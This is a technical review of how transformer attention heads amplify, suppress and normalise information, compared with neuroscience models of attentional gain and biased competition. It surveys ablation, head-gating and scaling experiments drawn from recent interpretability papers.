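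Errors in the baseline measurement are more serious because they flatten the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in the measured baseline comes from overlapping features or an imprecise concept vector, a true slope of 1.3 shrinks to about 1.04. With an average baseline of 1.5, the intercept rises to about 0.39. Real gain would then look almost exactly like a constant addition. Researchers could avoid this by setting the baseline themselves, for example by adding known amounts of the feature in an early layer.

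A clear slope of 1.3 could arise even if tokens only copy "red" from each other. An object covers 16 tokens, all of which may be about equally red. If a head adds 30% of the average "red" of the other 15 tokens to each one, every strength rises by a factor of about 1.3. In the formula for in-place amplification, this increase is the contribution from other positions. Changing the strength of "red" at one token while holding the others fixed would distinguish copying from in-place amplification. The slope for that token would be above 1 if the model amplified it in place and equal to 1 if the extra "red" came only from the other tokens.

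### Partial versions of the test

Neither Song and colleagues nor Mazaheri fitted such a line, and it's unclear whether anyone has done so for a transformer. Two other results are relevant to the question.

Another experiment by Mohapatra and Bassett comes closer to this question. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on tasks about arrows, in which the model had to answer "true" only if two arrows were both present. If the second arrow is absent, the answer is "false" whether or not the first is present, so the first arrow is relevant only when the second is present. They added the same fixed change to one head's output with the second arrow present and with it absent, and measured how much a later head's output changed. The mean squared change was 1.40 times as large in Gemma when the first arrow was relevant, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. The root-mean-square change was therefore roughly 1.18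 times as large in Gemma and 1.24 times as large in Qwen.

They measured each response against the same prompt without the push, which cancels any constant that the context adds. A steeper slope would produce a larger response to the same push. But they used only one size of push, so they could not check that the response grows in proportion to it. Squaring also discards the direction of the response, which might differ between the two situations. The push moves the model towards "true" only when the second arrow is present, so the later head may have been reacting to a changing answer rather than to a stronger fact.

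Measurements with released models suggest that a single multiplier would not be enough to describe how a task changes a head's effects. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, researchers pushed one head's output in both directions and divided the difference in a later response by the size of the push to get a local slope. When the task changed from checking for a path through two arrows to checking for one direct arrow, with the facts unchanged, the slope from this head to a later one rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its slope to a later point in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346, and its slope to a third site changed from negative to slightly positive. One gain factor on the head's whole output would have changed all three slopes in the same proportion. However, the pushes ran along directions that distinguish the two tasks, so they provide little evidence about how strongly the model represents any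 particular fact.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied a related question about whole hidden states in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences from several hidden sources, such as dice with different biases, and treated the source as the task. They split the variation in the hidden states into a part that depends on the task, a part that depends on the current token, and an interaction between the two. The interaction is zero if the task only adds a vector, but nonzero if the task multiplies the token's features.

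In Yan and colleagues' dice setting, the interaction between task and token made up at most 1.3% of the variation they analysed in any layer. In a harder setting, where each source had its own rules for which token follows which, the interaction made up at most about 2% in the first three layers but 42% and 51% in the last two. They conclude that the effects of task and token mostly add together, except in late layers.

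The small percentages are weaker evidence against gain than they appear. If the strengths are 1.0 and 2.0 in one task and both are multiplied by 1.3 in another, splitting these four numbers in the same way attributes about 85% of the variation to the token, 13% to the task and 1.5% to the interaction. A gain of the size that neuroscientists typically report could therefore be present in a layer that looks almost perfectly additive. The large interactions in the last layers aren't proof of gain either. In that setting, the right prediction depends on the combination of source and token, so the last layers would have to represent combinations however they computed them.

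## How heads suppress irrelevant information

Softmax suppresses information much as the normalization model does, by dividing by a shared total. A transformer can also weaken information without division. A head can give unwanted content a low score, write a vector that counteracts a feature, or attend to a token that contributes almost nothing.

Some of these forms of suppression resemble normalization but not biased competition, in which attention moves a neuron's response towards the one the attended stimulus would produce alone.

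### Losing weight to a competitor

Softmax lowers a position's weight whenever another position's score rises, and the result follows the pattern of biased competition. Suppose a head reads two positions, one with 10 units of "red" in its value and one with none. It would write 10 units if it read only the first, 0 if it read only the second, and 5 if their scores were equal. Starting from equal scores, adding 2 to the first raises the output from 5 to 8.8, while adding 2 to the second instead lowers it to 1.2. Lee and Maunsell's equation for MT neurons is a weighted average of the same kind.

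But this competition is indiscriminate. In the earlier example, "blue" and "The" lose the same proportion of their weight when "red" gains weight, although "blue" is much more likely to cause a wrong answer. To suppress "blue" in particular, the head has to lower that token's score.

### Negative matches

A head lowers a position's attention score when its QK circuit gives a feature in the query a negative match with a feature in that position's key. Luger and colleagues found an example, which they call same-set suppression, in a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that tends to attend from a country to cities outside it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

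They then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices turn this positive similarity negative.

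The −0.47 is the more informative figure because the queries sum to zero after the average is subtracted. A key that has a negative similarity to one country's query will therefore have a slightly positive average similarity to the others.

The same pattern appeared in a passage about a trip to Zambia that mentioned Ivory Coast once. The head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features, with a weight of 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so much of the drop came from removing Ivory Coast rather than from matching Zambia. They consider same-set suppression only part of what this head does with places.

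A negative match acts like a gain factor below 1, and softmax redistributes the lost weight to the other positions. This fits biased competition, which does not specify where the bias comes from. It fits feature-similarity gain less well, because that model predicts suppression of whatever differs from the target, while this head suppresses the cities that belong with the country.

### Writing against a feature

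In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that suppress information for a particular task, which is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last position, "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and write a vector that makes the name movers attend less to "John". When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sentence about three unrelated people, the name movers attended more to "John".

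The vector carries both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, predicts the model's preference between the two names with a regression that weights the position signal at 2.31 and the name signal at 0.99. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly suppress a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. This closely resembles biased competition, because a separate signal biases the competition between two names, which the name movers' softmax then resolves.

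The circuit also contains heads that attend to a name and directly lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains the main role of one of these heads. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" because it has already appeared. When they do, the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, the query produced when the model predicts a token matches that token's key better than any other key. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except attend to predicted tokens and lower their logits, the remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in web text. They found similar heads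 in GPT-2 Medium and weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

Copy suppression lowers a prediction's logit by subtracting an amount that depends on that prediction's own strength, whereas normalization divides each prediction by an amount that depends on the strength of the whole pool. Predictions compete only at the end, when the model applies softmax to the logits. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 then divides its odds by 2.72 and raises the probability of every other word.

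Because the suppression depends on the prediction, it partly hides the effect of ablating other heads. If researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads suppress less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery from that ablation to this reduced suppression.

### Denoising heads

Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to ignore irrelevant information. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* that examples help by removing information the task doesn't need.

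In one study, researchers trained a filter that kept only a few dimensions of the residual stream at the last position. With no examples in the prompt, the filter raised accuracy on a sentiment task from near zero to a high level. The researchers then removed the filter, added examples to the prompt, and measured how much of the variation in the stream lay in the dimensions the filter had kept. This share rose with the number of examples. The "denoising heads" are those whose ablation markedly lowered this share.

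The table shows average accuracy on six classification tasks with eight examples in the prompt. The control column gives the accuracy after ablating the same number of random heads in each layer.

| Model | Correct label among the examples | All heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
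| Qwen 2.5 3B | Yes | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | No | 48.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

The denoising heads matter most when the correct label is missing from the examples, because induction heads then have nothing to copy. The two groups of heads rarely overlap. Cho and colleagues write that ablating the denoising heads almost eliminates accuracy on missing labels. This overstates the results for the models in the table, although they searched only some of these models' layers for denoising heads and may have missed some.

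It's unclear whether these heads suppress irrelevant information. If ablating them lowers the share of variation that lies in the task's dimensions, the heads could have been suppressing irrelevant information or amplifying relevant information, since either would raise that share.

The finding may not extend to instructions either. A written instruction improved accuracy, but the measurements stayed close to those for a prompt with no instruction or examples. Filtering also failed on country–capital pairs, where each input has its own answer, so the model can't discard what distinguishes one input from another.

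### Attending to nothing

When the text contains nothing relevant to a head, the head often attends to an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions regardless of the text's content. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different positions in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text.

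A sink lets a head write little only if its value is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit on the length of a sink's value v:

|v| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then these limits also bound the length of the sink's value. For example, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and V = 10, the sink's value can be no longer than about 1.7.

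Attention sinks suppress a head's output only when their value vectors are close to zero. In the vision transformer DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting one of these values to zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them. A second group, in deeper layers, had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position.

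*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a sink can be unavoidable. In the task it studies, a model must do nothing until a trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero only by placing nearly all attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. A model that uses ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink.

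Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 model builds its sink:

1. The MLP in the first layer turns the first token's position vector into a vector with three extremely large numbers.
2. In later layers, the heads' key matrices read those numbers strongly and produce a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a constant that each head adds to all its queries.
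3. The match between this key and the bias raises the first token's score by the same amount for every position that reads it.

They tested the circuit by altering its parts and measuring how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of a text.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 1.7% |
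| Swap the MLP's versions of the first two position vectors | 3.5% |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Remove the key weights that read the three large numbers | 36.7% |
| Remove three random sets of key weights | 56.3% |

The sink therefore depends on the first token's position, not on which word is there. But this circuit isn't universal, as Ran-Milo and colleagues note that sinks also form in models without query biases, without MLPs and without position vectors.

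### A sink as the constant in normalization

A token with a near-zero value can stand in for σ, the constant that softmax lacks. None of these papers makes this comparison, so what follows is a derivation rather than a published finding.

Let Z be *e* raised to the power of the sink's score, and suppose that its value is zero. With A_j·E_j for the exponentials at the other positions, as before, the weight of position *j* is

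a_j = A_j·E_j / (Σ_k A_k·E_k + Z)

where the sum leaves out the sink. If there are *n* other positions and S is the average of A·E over them, this becomes

a_j = (1/n) · A_j·E_j / (S + Z/n)

Apart from the factor 1/n, this is Reynolds and Heeger's equation with σ = Z/n. The sink adds nothing to the output, and the weights on the other tokens sum to less than 1.

The table shows what the constant does when a head reads "red", "blue" and a sink with a score of 3.

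| Scores of "red" and "blue" | Weights without the sink | Weights with the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.24 and 0.09 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.42 and 0.16 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.67 and 0.24 |

Raising both scores equally has no effect unless there is a sink, in which case the head writes more as the scores rise. The increase levels off as the sink's share shrinks, much as a neuron's response levels off at high contrast. This weakens the objection that a head can't lower all its weights at once. However, the ratio of "red" to "blue" is the same in every row, so the sink adds normalization without favouring either.

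In the normalization model, σ is constant, but a sink's score can vary with the query. GPT-2's query bias makes part of the score constant. The part that varies lets a head raise or lower Z, a form of control that the normalization model lacks. In a text ten times as long, the sink's score would have to rise by 2.3 to keep Z/n the same.

A modified softmax described in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, provides some indirect support. It adds 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to a built-in sink with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. With this change, attention to the first token fell from 65% to 3.3%, as expected if that token had been supplying the constant. According to the survey, sinks do not form under sigmoid attention, which weights each position independently.

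### Designs with built-in suppression

Gated attention lets each head directly reduce its output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each number in a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the residual stream at the receiving position. In their experiments, gating lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

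Adding gates to the attention heads of a language model with 15 billion parameters lowered its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 6.026 to 5.761. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because using one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding 400 million parameters elsewhere lowered it only to 5.964.

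Qiu and colleagues conclude that multiplying works better than adding, but their additive version used a different activation function. When they used that function in both versions, perplexity was 5.822 for multiplying and 5.821 for adding. The experiment therefore doesn't show that multiplying is itself better.

The gate acts after softmax, as the gain in Boynton's model acts after normalization. A gate for a whole head weakens everything the head reads by the same factor, so it does not bias the competition between positions. Gating may also change which kinds of sinks a model forms. Fesser and colleagues found that gating in vision transformers eliminated the near-empty sinks but increased the number of sinks that spread a shared vector.

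In *Differential Transformer* (2024), each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts the second, multiplied by a factor λ, from the first, so that weight both sets give to irrelevant tokens cancels out. For three tokens, if the first set is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the second is 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and λ is 0.5, the result is 0.52, −0.01 and −0.01. A negative weight, which softmax alone can't produce, makes the head subtract some of that token's value vector from its output. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that the design has as many parameters as ordinary attention but needs much more computation and memory.

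van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, apply a similar idea to vision transformers without a second set of queries and keys. They compute the usual softmax and a "softmin", which gives the lowest scores the most weight. They subtract a learned multiple of the softmin from the softmax, replace negative results with a tiny positive number, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a multiple of 1, the first position ends up with practically all the weight, compared with 0.67 under softmax.

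The table compares small vision models trained from scratch. The first three columns show classification accuracy, and the last two show average precision, a measure of how well a model detects objects.

| Attention | ImageNet photographs | Drawings and other renditions | Waterbirds on land | COCO photographs | COCO objects on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 38.2% | 37.5% |
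| Differential | 79.1% | 39.2% | 82.9% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Inhibited | 79.0% | 40.4% | 83.8% | 38.6% | 38.6% |

Inhibition made almost no difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It helped more when the background was misleading, as with waterbirds on land, though by at most about two percentage points. This suggests that the models relied less on irrelevant parts of the image with inhibition. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to biased competition because it weakens low-scoring positions and then gives their weight to the others.

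## Whether turning heads up or down changes the answer

A head can shift its attention from one token to another without changing what it writes. If the values at two tokens each contain 10 units of "red", the head writes 10 units whether its weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Even when a head's output changes, later layers may not use it. So a head can attend to relevant words without affecting the answer. To find out whether it does affect the answer, researchers usually turn the head down or up and see what the model does.

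### The dispute over attention weights

Early studies often treated attention weights as explanations because the weights seem to show which words a model relied on. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers came to doubt this. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that the weights were only weakly related to other measures of importance. Removing a token with a high weight often made little difference, while removing one with a low weight sometimes ruined the prediction.

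Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Kadem and Zheng, the dispute was resolved by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model does. If a film-review classifier attends to "awful", that is a plausible explanation of its verdict, but it isn't faithful if the verdict stays the same when the word is removed.

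Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, so researchers turned to ablation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT to zero, one at a time, and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

### Ranking heads by what they write

Attention weights describe only where a head reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) tests whether also looking at what heads write is a more reliable way to find the important ones. It uses NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks about it in different words. For instance, the text might mention that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in Paris. An older method looks for heads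 that attend to the token the model then produces, so it would miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki".

Their score, called LOCOS, starts with how much each position *j* adds to the logit of the correct answer through one head:

contribution of j = a_ij · (v_j W_O) · u

where u is the direction in the model's output matrix that stands for the answer token. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the sentence that contains the fact, then subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. Suppose a 10-token sentence contributes 1.5 in total and the other 990 tokens contribute 9.9, or 0.1 per ten tokens. The head then scores 1.4. The subtraction cancels out heads that favour the answer whatever they read.

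Gema and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its query with the head's average query. The head could still produce output, but its query no longer depended on the prompt. The table shows the results of ablating the 50 highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Method of ranking heads | ROUGE-L after ablating 50 heads |
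|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Attended token matches the answer, ranked on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attended token matches the answer, ranked on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention weights, with the same subtraction as LOCOS | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. About half of the improvement over the older method came from comparing the relevant sentence with the rest of the text, since making that comparison with attention weights alone achieved that much. Across six models, LOCOS found more damaging heads than the attention-only version in three and did about as well in two. It did worse in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads left a score of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the attention-only version. So attention weights can identify important heads if researchers compare them across positions, but adding what the heads write makes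 the ranking more reliable.

The top heads were selected because they raise the logit of the correct answer, so it may be unsurprising that ablating them hurts performance. As a control, Gema and colleagues also ablated heads from the bottom of the ranking, which raised that logit about as strongly but mainly from irrelevant parts of the text. Ablating these bottom heads had almost no effect. Ablating the top heads left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts nearly intact.

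LOCOS is better at finding a group of important heads than at ranking its members. The top ten heads ranked by LOCOS and by activation patching had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS's advantage over the older method was also less consistent on other long-text benchmarks. On one that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But across two benchmarks and six models, ablating LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the twelve cases.

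### A gate for each head

Ablation switches a head off, while a gain factor can scale its output by any amount. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in a model by a gate between 0 and 1. They froze the model's weights and adjusted all the gates together to make the correct text as likely as possible.

A gate that ends up near 1 can mean that the model needs the head, or only that nothing pushed the gate away from 1. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 (G⁺) and once with slight pressure towards 0 (G⁻). They used the two results to score each head on three roles. The gate values below are made up.

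| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.95 | 0.90 | G⁻ = 0.90 |
| Interfering | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 − G⁺ = 0.95 |
| Irrelevant | 0.97 | 0.04 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) = 0.93 |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 26% of heads facilitated a set of grammar tasks, and 63% were irrelevant to them. The figures were similar for common-sense questions, but 53% of heads facilitated mathematics tasks. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and switching off interfering heads made it more likely. Interfering heads therefore differ from Cho and colleagues' denoising heads, which help the model when they are active.

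Heads often changed roles when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with a different random seed. On the grammar tasks, 72.1% of heads in the smallest model were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.2% were in all ten. They conclude that the model contains several overlapping sets of heads, any of which is enough for the task, so a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Roles were more consistent in mathematics, where 38.3% of the smallest model's heads were facilitating in every run. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure, which may stop at different solutions of similar quality.

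Nam and colleagues also compared their gates with the function vectors introduced by Todd and colleagues in 2023, who gave models prompts with ten examples of a task, such as pairing words with their opposites. Todd and colleagues then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and patched in one head's output from intact prompts. The heads that most restored the right answer carry information about the task, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, these heads had much higher facilitation scores than other heads, so two quite different methods partly agree.

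Nam and colleagues fitted another version of the gates to preserve performance when the prompt gave examples of the task and destroy it when the prompt stated the task as an instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with an instruction. Gates fitted to do the reverse reduced accuracy with examples to zero, but they also reduced accuracy with an instruction to 21%. Learning a task from examples and following an instruction therefore depend on partly different heads, and the overlap varies with the task.

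### Turning a concept up

A gate that stops at 1 can't show what happens when a head contributes more than usual. In *Head Pursuit* (NeurIPS 2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues multiplied head outputs by factors outside the gate's range. They first looked for heads that specialise in a concept. The model's output matrix has one direction for each token, so they took the directions for a list of related words, such as colours, and tried to rebuild each head's outputs from them. Their algorithm adds one direction at a time, choosing the one that best fits the part of the outputs not yet rebuilt. They counted the heads whose outputs were rebuilt best as specialists.

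To suppress a concept, they multiplied the specialist heads' outputs by −1, which goes further than removing them. If the residual stream contains 2 units of a colour feature and a head adds 3, removing the head lowers the total from 5 to 2, while reversing its output lowers it to −1. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of its heads, clearly reduced performance on quiz questions whose answers were countries. Performance fell less on other questions, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

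LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, gave similar results. Reversing 16 heads almost eliminated colour words from its captions, while the captions kept more than 80% of their original score for similarity to human captions. In one example, a dog's "pink sweater" became a "sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 specialist heads by 5 increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. The heads for sentiment and quantity words behaved the same way.

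Some heads seem to serve related tasks. When Basile and colleagues reversed the 16 heads selected for photographs of house numbers, accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 12% of normal. Reversing the heads selected for handwritten digits lowered it less, to 28%. Reversing the heads selected for satellite images had no effect on either digit task. Accuracy on traffic signs was easier to disrupt, and reversing even the heads selected for textures reduced it to 72% of normal.

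These multipliers changed how often the model's output mentioned a concept, but counting colour words doesn't show whether the model detected colours any better. It might just have produced more colour words, including wrong ones. Lindsay and Miller could separate these effects in their image classifier because they measured false positives, which increased at high gain. Similarity to human captions is only an indirect check of accuracy.

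Amplifying a whole head's output strengthens the task-relevant features and everything else in it. In an earlier paper, *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) instead split each head's output into its principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and learned a separate weight for each. They report that this often matched full fine-tuning on image classification, with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. Like Nam and colleagues, they distinguish components a model can lose without harm from components whose removal improves it.

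### Removing and shifting "cognitive heads"

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) both removed heads and strengthened them in a different way. They broke 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and labelled each smaller question with one of eight functions, such as retrieval or mathematical calculation. They then trained a classifier to predict the function from the outputs of all the heads, and selected the heads that most influenced its prediction.

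Nearly turning these heads off, by multiplying their outputs by 0.001, changed the answers far more than doing the same to random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 84.7% of retrieval answers stayed close to the original when random heads were off, compared with 8.2% when the retrieval heads were off. But the heads were not always specific to their function. Only 33.3% of the model's answers about stored knowledge stayed close to the original when the retrieval heads were off, compared with 38.4% when the heads selected for recalling knowledge were off. By another measure of similarity, turning off the recall heads changed these answers more.

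Two small tests measured whether the answers were correct. Ma and colleagues "augmented" a head by taking the difference between its average outputs on correct and incorrect answers and adding a multiple of that difference to its current output.

| Model | Task | Unchanged | Heads turned off | Heads augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 retrieval questions | 57.1% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 49 retrieval questions | 51.0% | 12.2% | 69.4% |
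| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 maths problems | 82% | 38% | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 maths problems | 91% | 37% | 92% |

Llama got only three more retrieval questions and two more maths problems right. Qwen3 4B's improvement of nine retrieval questions is more impressive, but Ma and colleagues don't report augmenting random heads for comparison. Augmenting is also a form of steering rather than gain, because it adds the same vector whether the head's own output is strong or weak, and it can introduce content absent from that output.

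### Scaling as a way of adapting a model

Developers usually adapt a trained model to a new field by changing its weights, which often makes the model worse at what it learned before. To avoid this, *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes GAIN, a method named after gain in the cortex. GAIN keeps the original weights unchanged and learns one multiplier for each number in the heads' outputs.

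If h is the row of numbers that the heads in a layer produce, and S is a matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

(h S) W_O = h (S W_O)

because the order in which one groups matrix products doesn't matter. The left side scales the activations before they reach the output matrix, and the right side scales the rows of the matrix. Suppose that h is (2, 3), the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5, and the rows of W_O are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Scaling the activations gives (3, 1.5), and the matrix turns this into (3, 1.5, 7.5). Scaling the matrix instead makes its rows (1.5, 0, 3) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and multiplying (2, 3) by these also gives (3, 1.5, 7.5). Developers can therefore store the multipliers in the weights after training, at no extra cost when the model runs.

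Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in turn, starting with medical abstracts. They compared GAIN with LoRA, which adds a small learned matrix to the original weights.

| Method | Perplexity on medical text after medical training | After seven further kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN | −2.9% | −2.2% |
| LoRA | −9.8% | +22.6% |

LoRA learned the medical text better at first but then lost more than it had gained. A version of GAIN that also scales the MLPs lowered perplexity on earlier texts by 7–13% in five models with up to 70 billion parameters, while LoRA raised it by 18–36%.

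Yao and colleagues attribute this to a property of scaling. Multiplying a matrix's rows by positive numbers can't let it reach new directions in the residual stream, but adding another matrix can. However, the output matrix in GPT-2 Large is square, with 1,280 rows and columns. If it has full rank, it already reaches every direction, so neither method could add new ones. A simpler explanation is that GAIN made only small changes, with multipliers between 0.94 and 1.06 for this model. That may not be the full explanation, because LoRA still caused forgetting of earlier texts at a lower learning rate.

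GAIN resembles gain in the cortex in that it strengthens or weakens signals that the heads already produce. Its multipliers are even smaller than typical attention effects in the brain. But they stay fixed after training, so unlike gain in selective attention, they can't respond to a change of goal, such as a new question in the prompt.

### Heads that resemble brain activity

If heads and brains select information in similar ways, we might expect the most brain-like heads to matter most. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by asking people and models to complete sequences with eight different patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B.

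An earlier experiment recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes while they looked at the symbols. For every pair of patterns, Pinier and colleagues calculated how much the responses over the front of the scalp differed, then did the same for each attention head's outputs. An attention head counts as brain-aligned if the pairs that differ most in its outputs also differ most in the recordings.

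Researchers ranked the heads of 17 language models by brain alignment and removed them, starting with the most aligned. For comparison, they also removed function-vector heads and concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues (2026) identified concept heads in a follow-up to the work on function vectors. They found that the heads that contribute most to the right answer often represent the same relation differently when the format changes, while concept heads represent it consistently across formats and languages.

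| Heads removed first | Largest average loss of accuracy, compared with removing random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-aligned heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In every model, a head's brain alignment was almost unrelated to its effect on the correct answer under patching. The average rank correlation was 0.017, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Still, removing the brain-aligned heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The large gap between the brain-aligned heads and the function-vector heads is partly expected, because the researchers chose the function-vector heads for their effect on the answer.

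Many brain-aligned heads attended mostly either to repeated symbols or to a symbol that appeared only once. Pinier and colleagues call the second group novelty heads. Their attention correlated with where people looked, at 0.37 on average. Yet removing them usually did less harm than removing random heads. After losing 800 novelty heads, about 16% of its total heads, Llama 3.1 70B still solved 63.5% of the puzzles, down from 71.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%.

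In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the right answer. Function-vector heads attended to that symbol too but contributed little, so you can't tell from where a head attends whether the model depends on that head.

The study compares heads with one kind of brain recording, averaged over people, using only 28 pairs of patterns. The recordings could reflect how people inspected the symbols as much as how they reasoned about them. They also don't measure gain, so the result doesn't show whether heads and neurons change their responses in the same way.

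### Compensation after ablation

Removing a head changes the residual stream that later heads read, and they may respond to it differently. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, heads that start to copy the right name when the usual name movers are removed. The negative heads that McDougall and colleagues studied also suppress the name less in that case. If a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer and other heads make up 2 of this when it is missing, ablating it lowers the logit by only 1, which understates its normal contribution by two thirds.

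Layer normalization can produce a similar effect without any backup heads. Suppose one head's output has length 6, the rest of the residual stream has length 8, and the two are at right angles, so the full stream has length 10. Ablating the head shrinks the stream to 8. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, so every other feature reaches the next layer 25% stronger.

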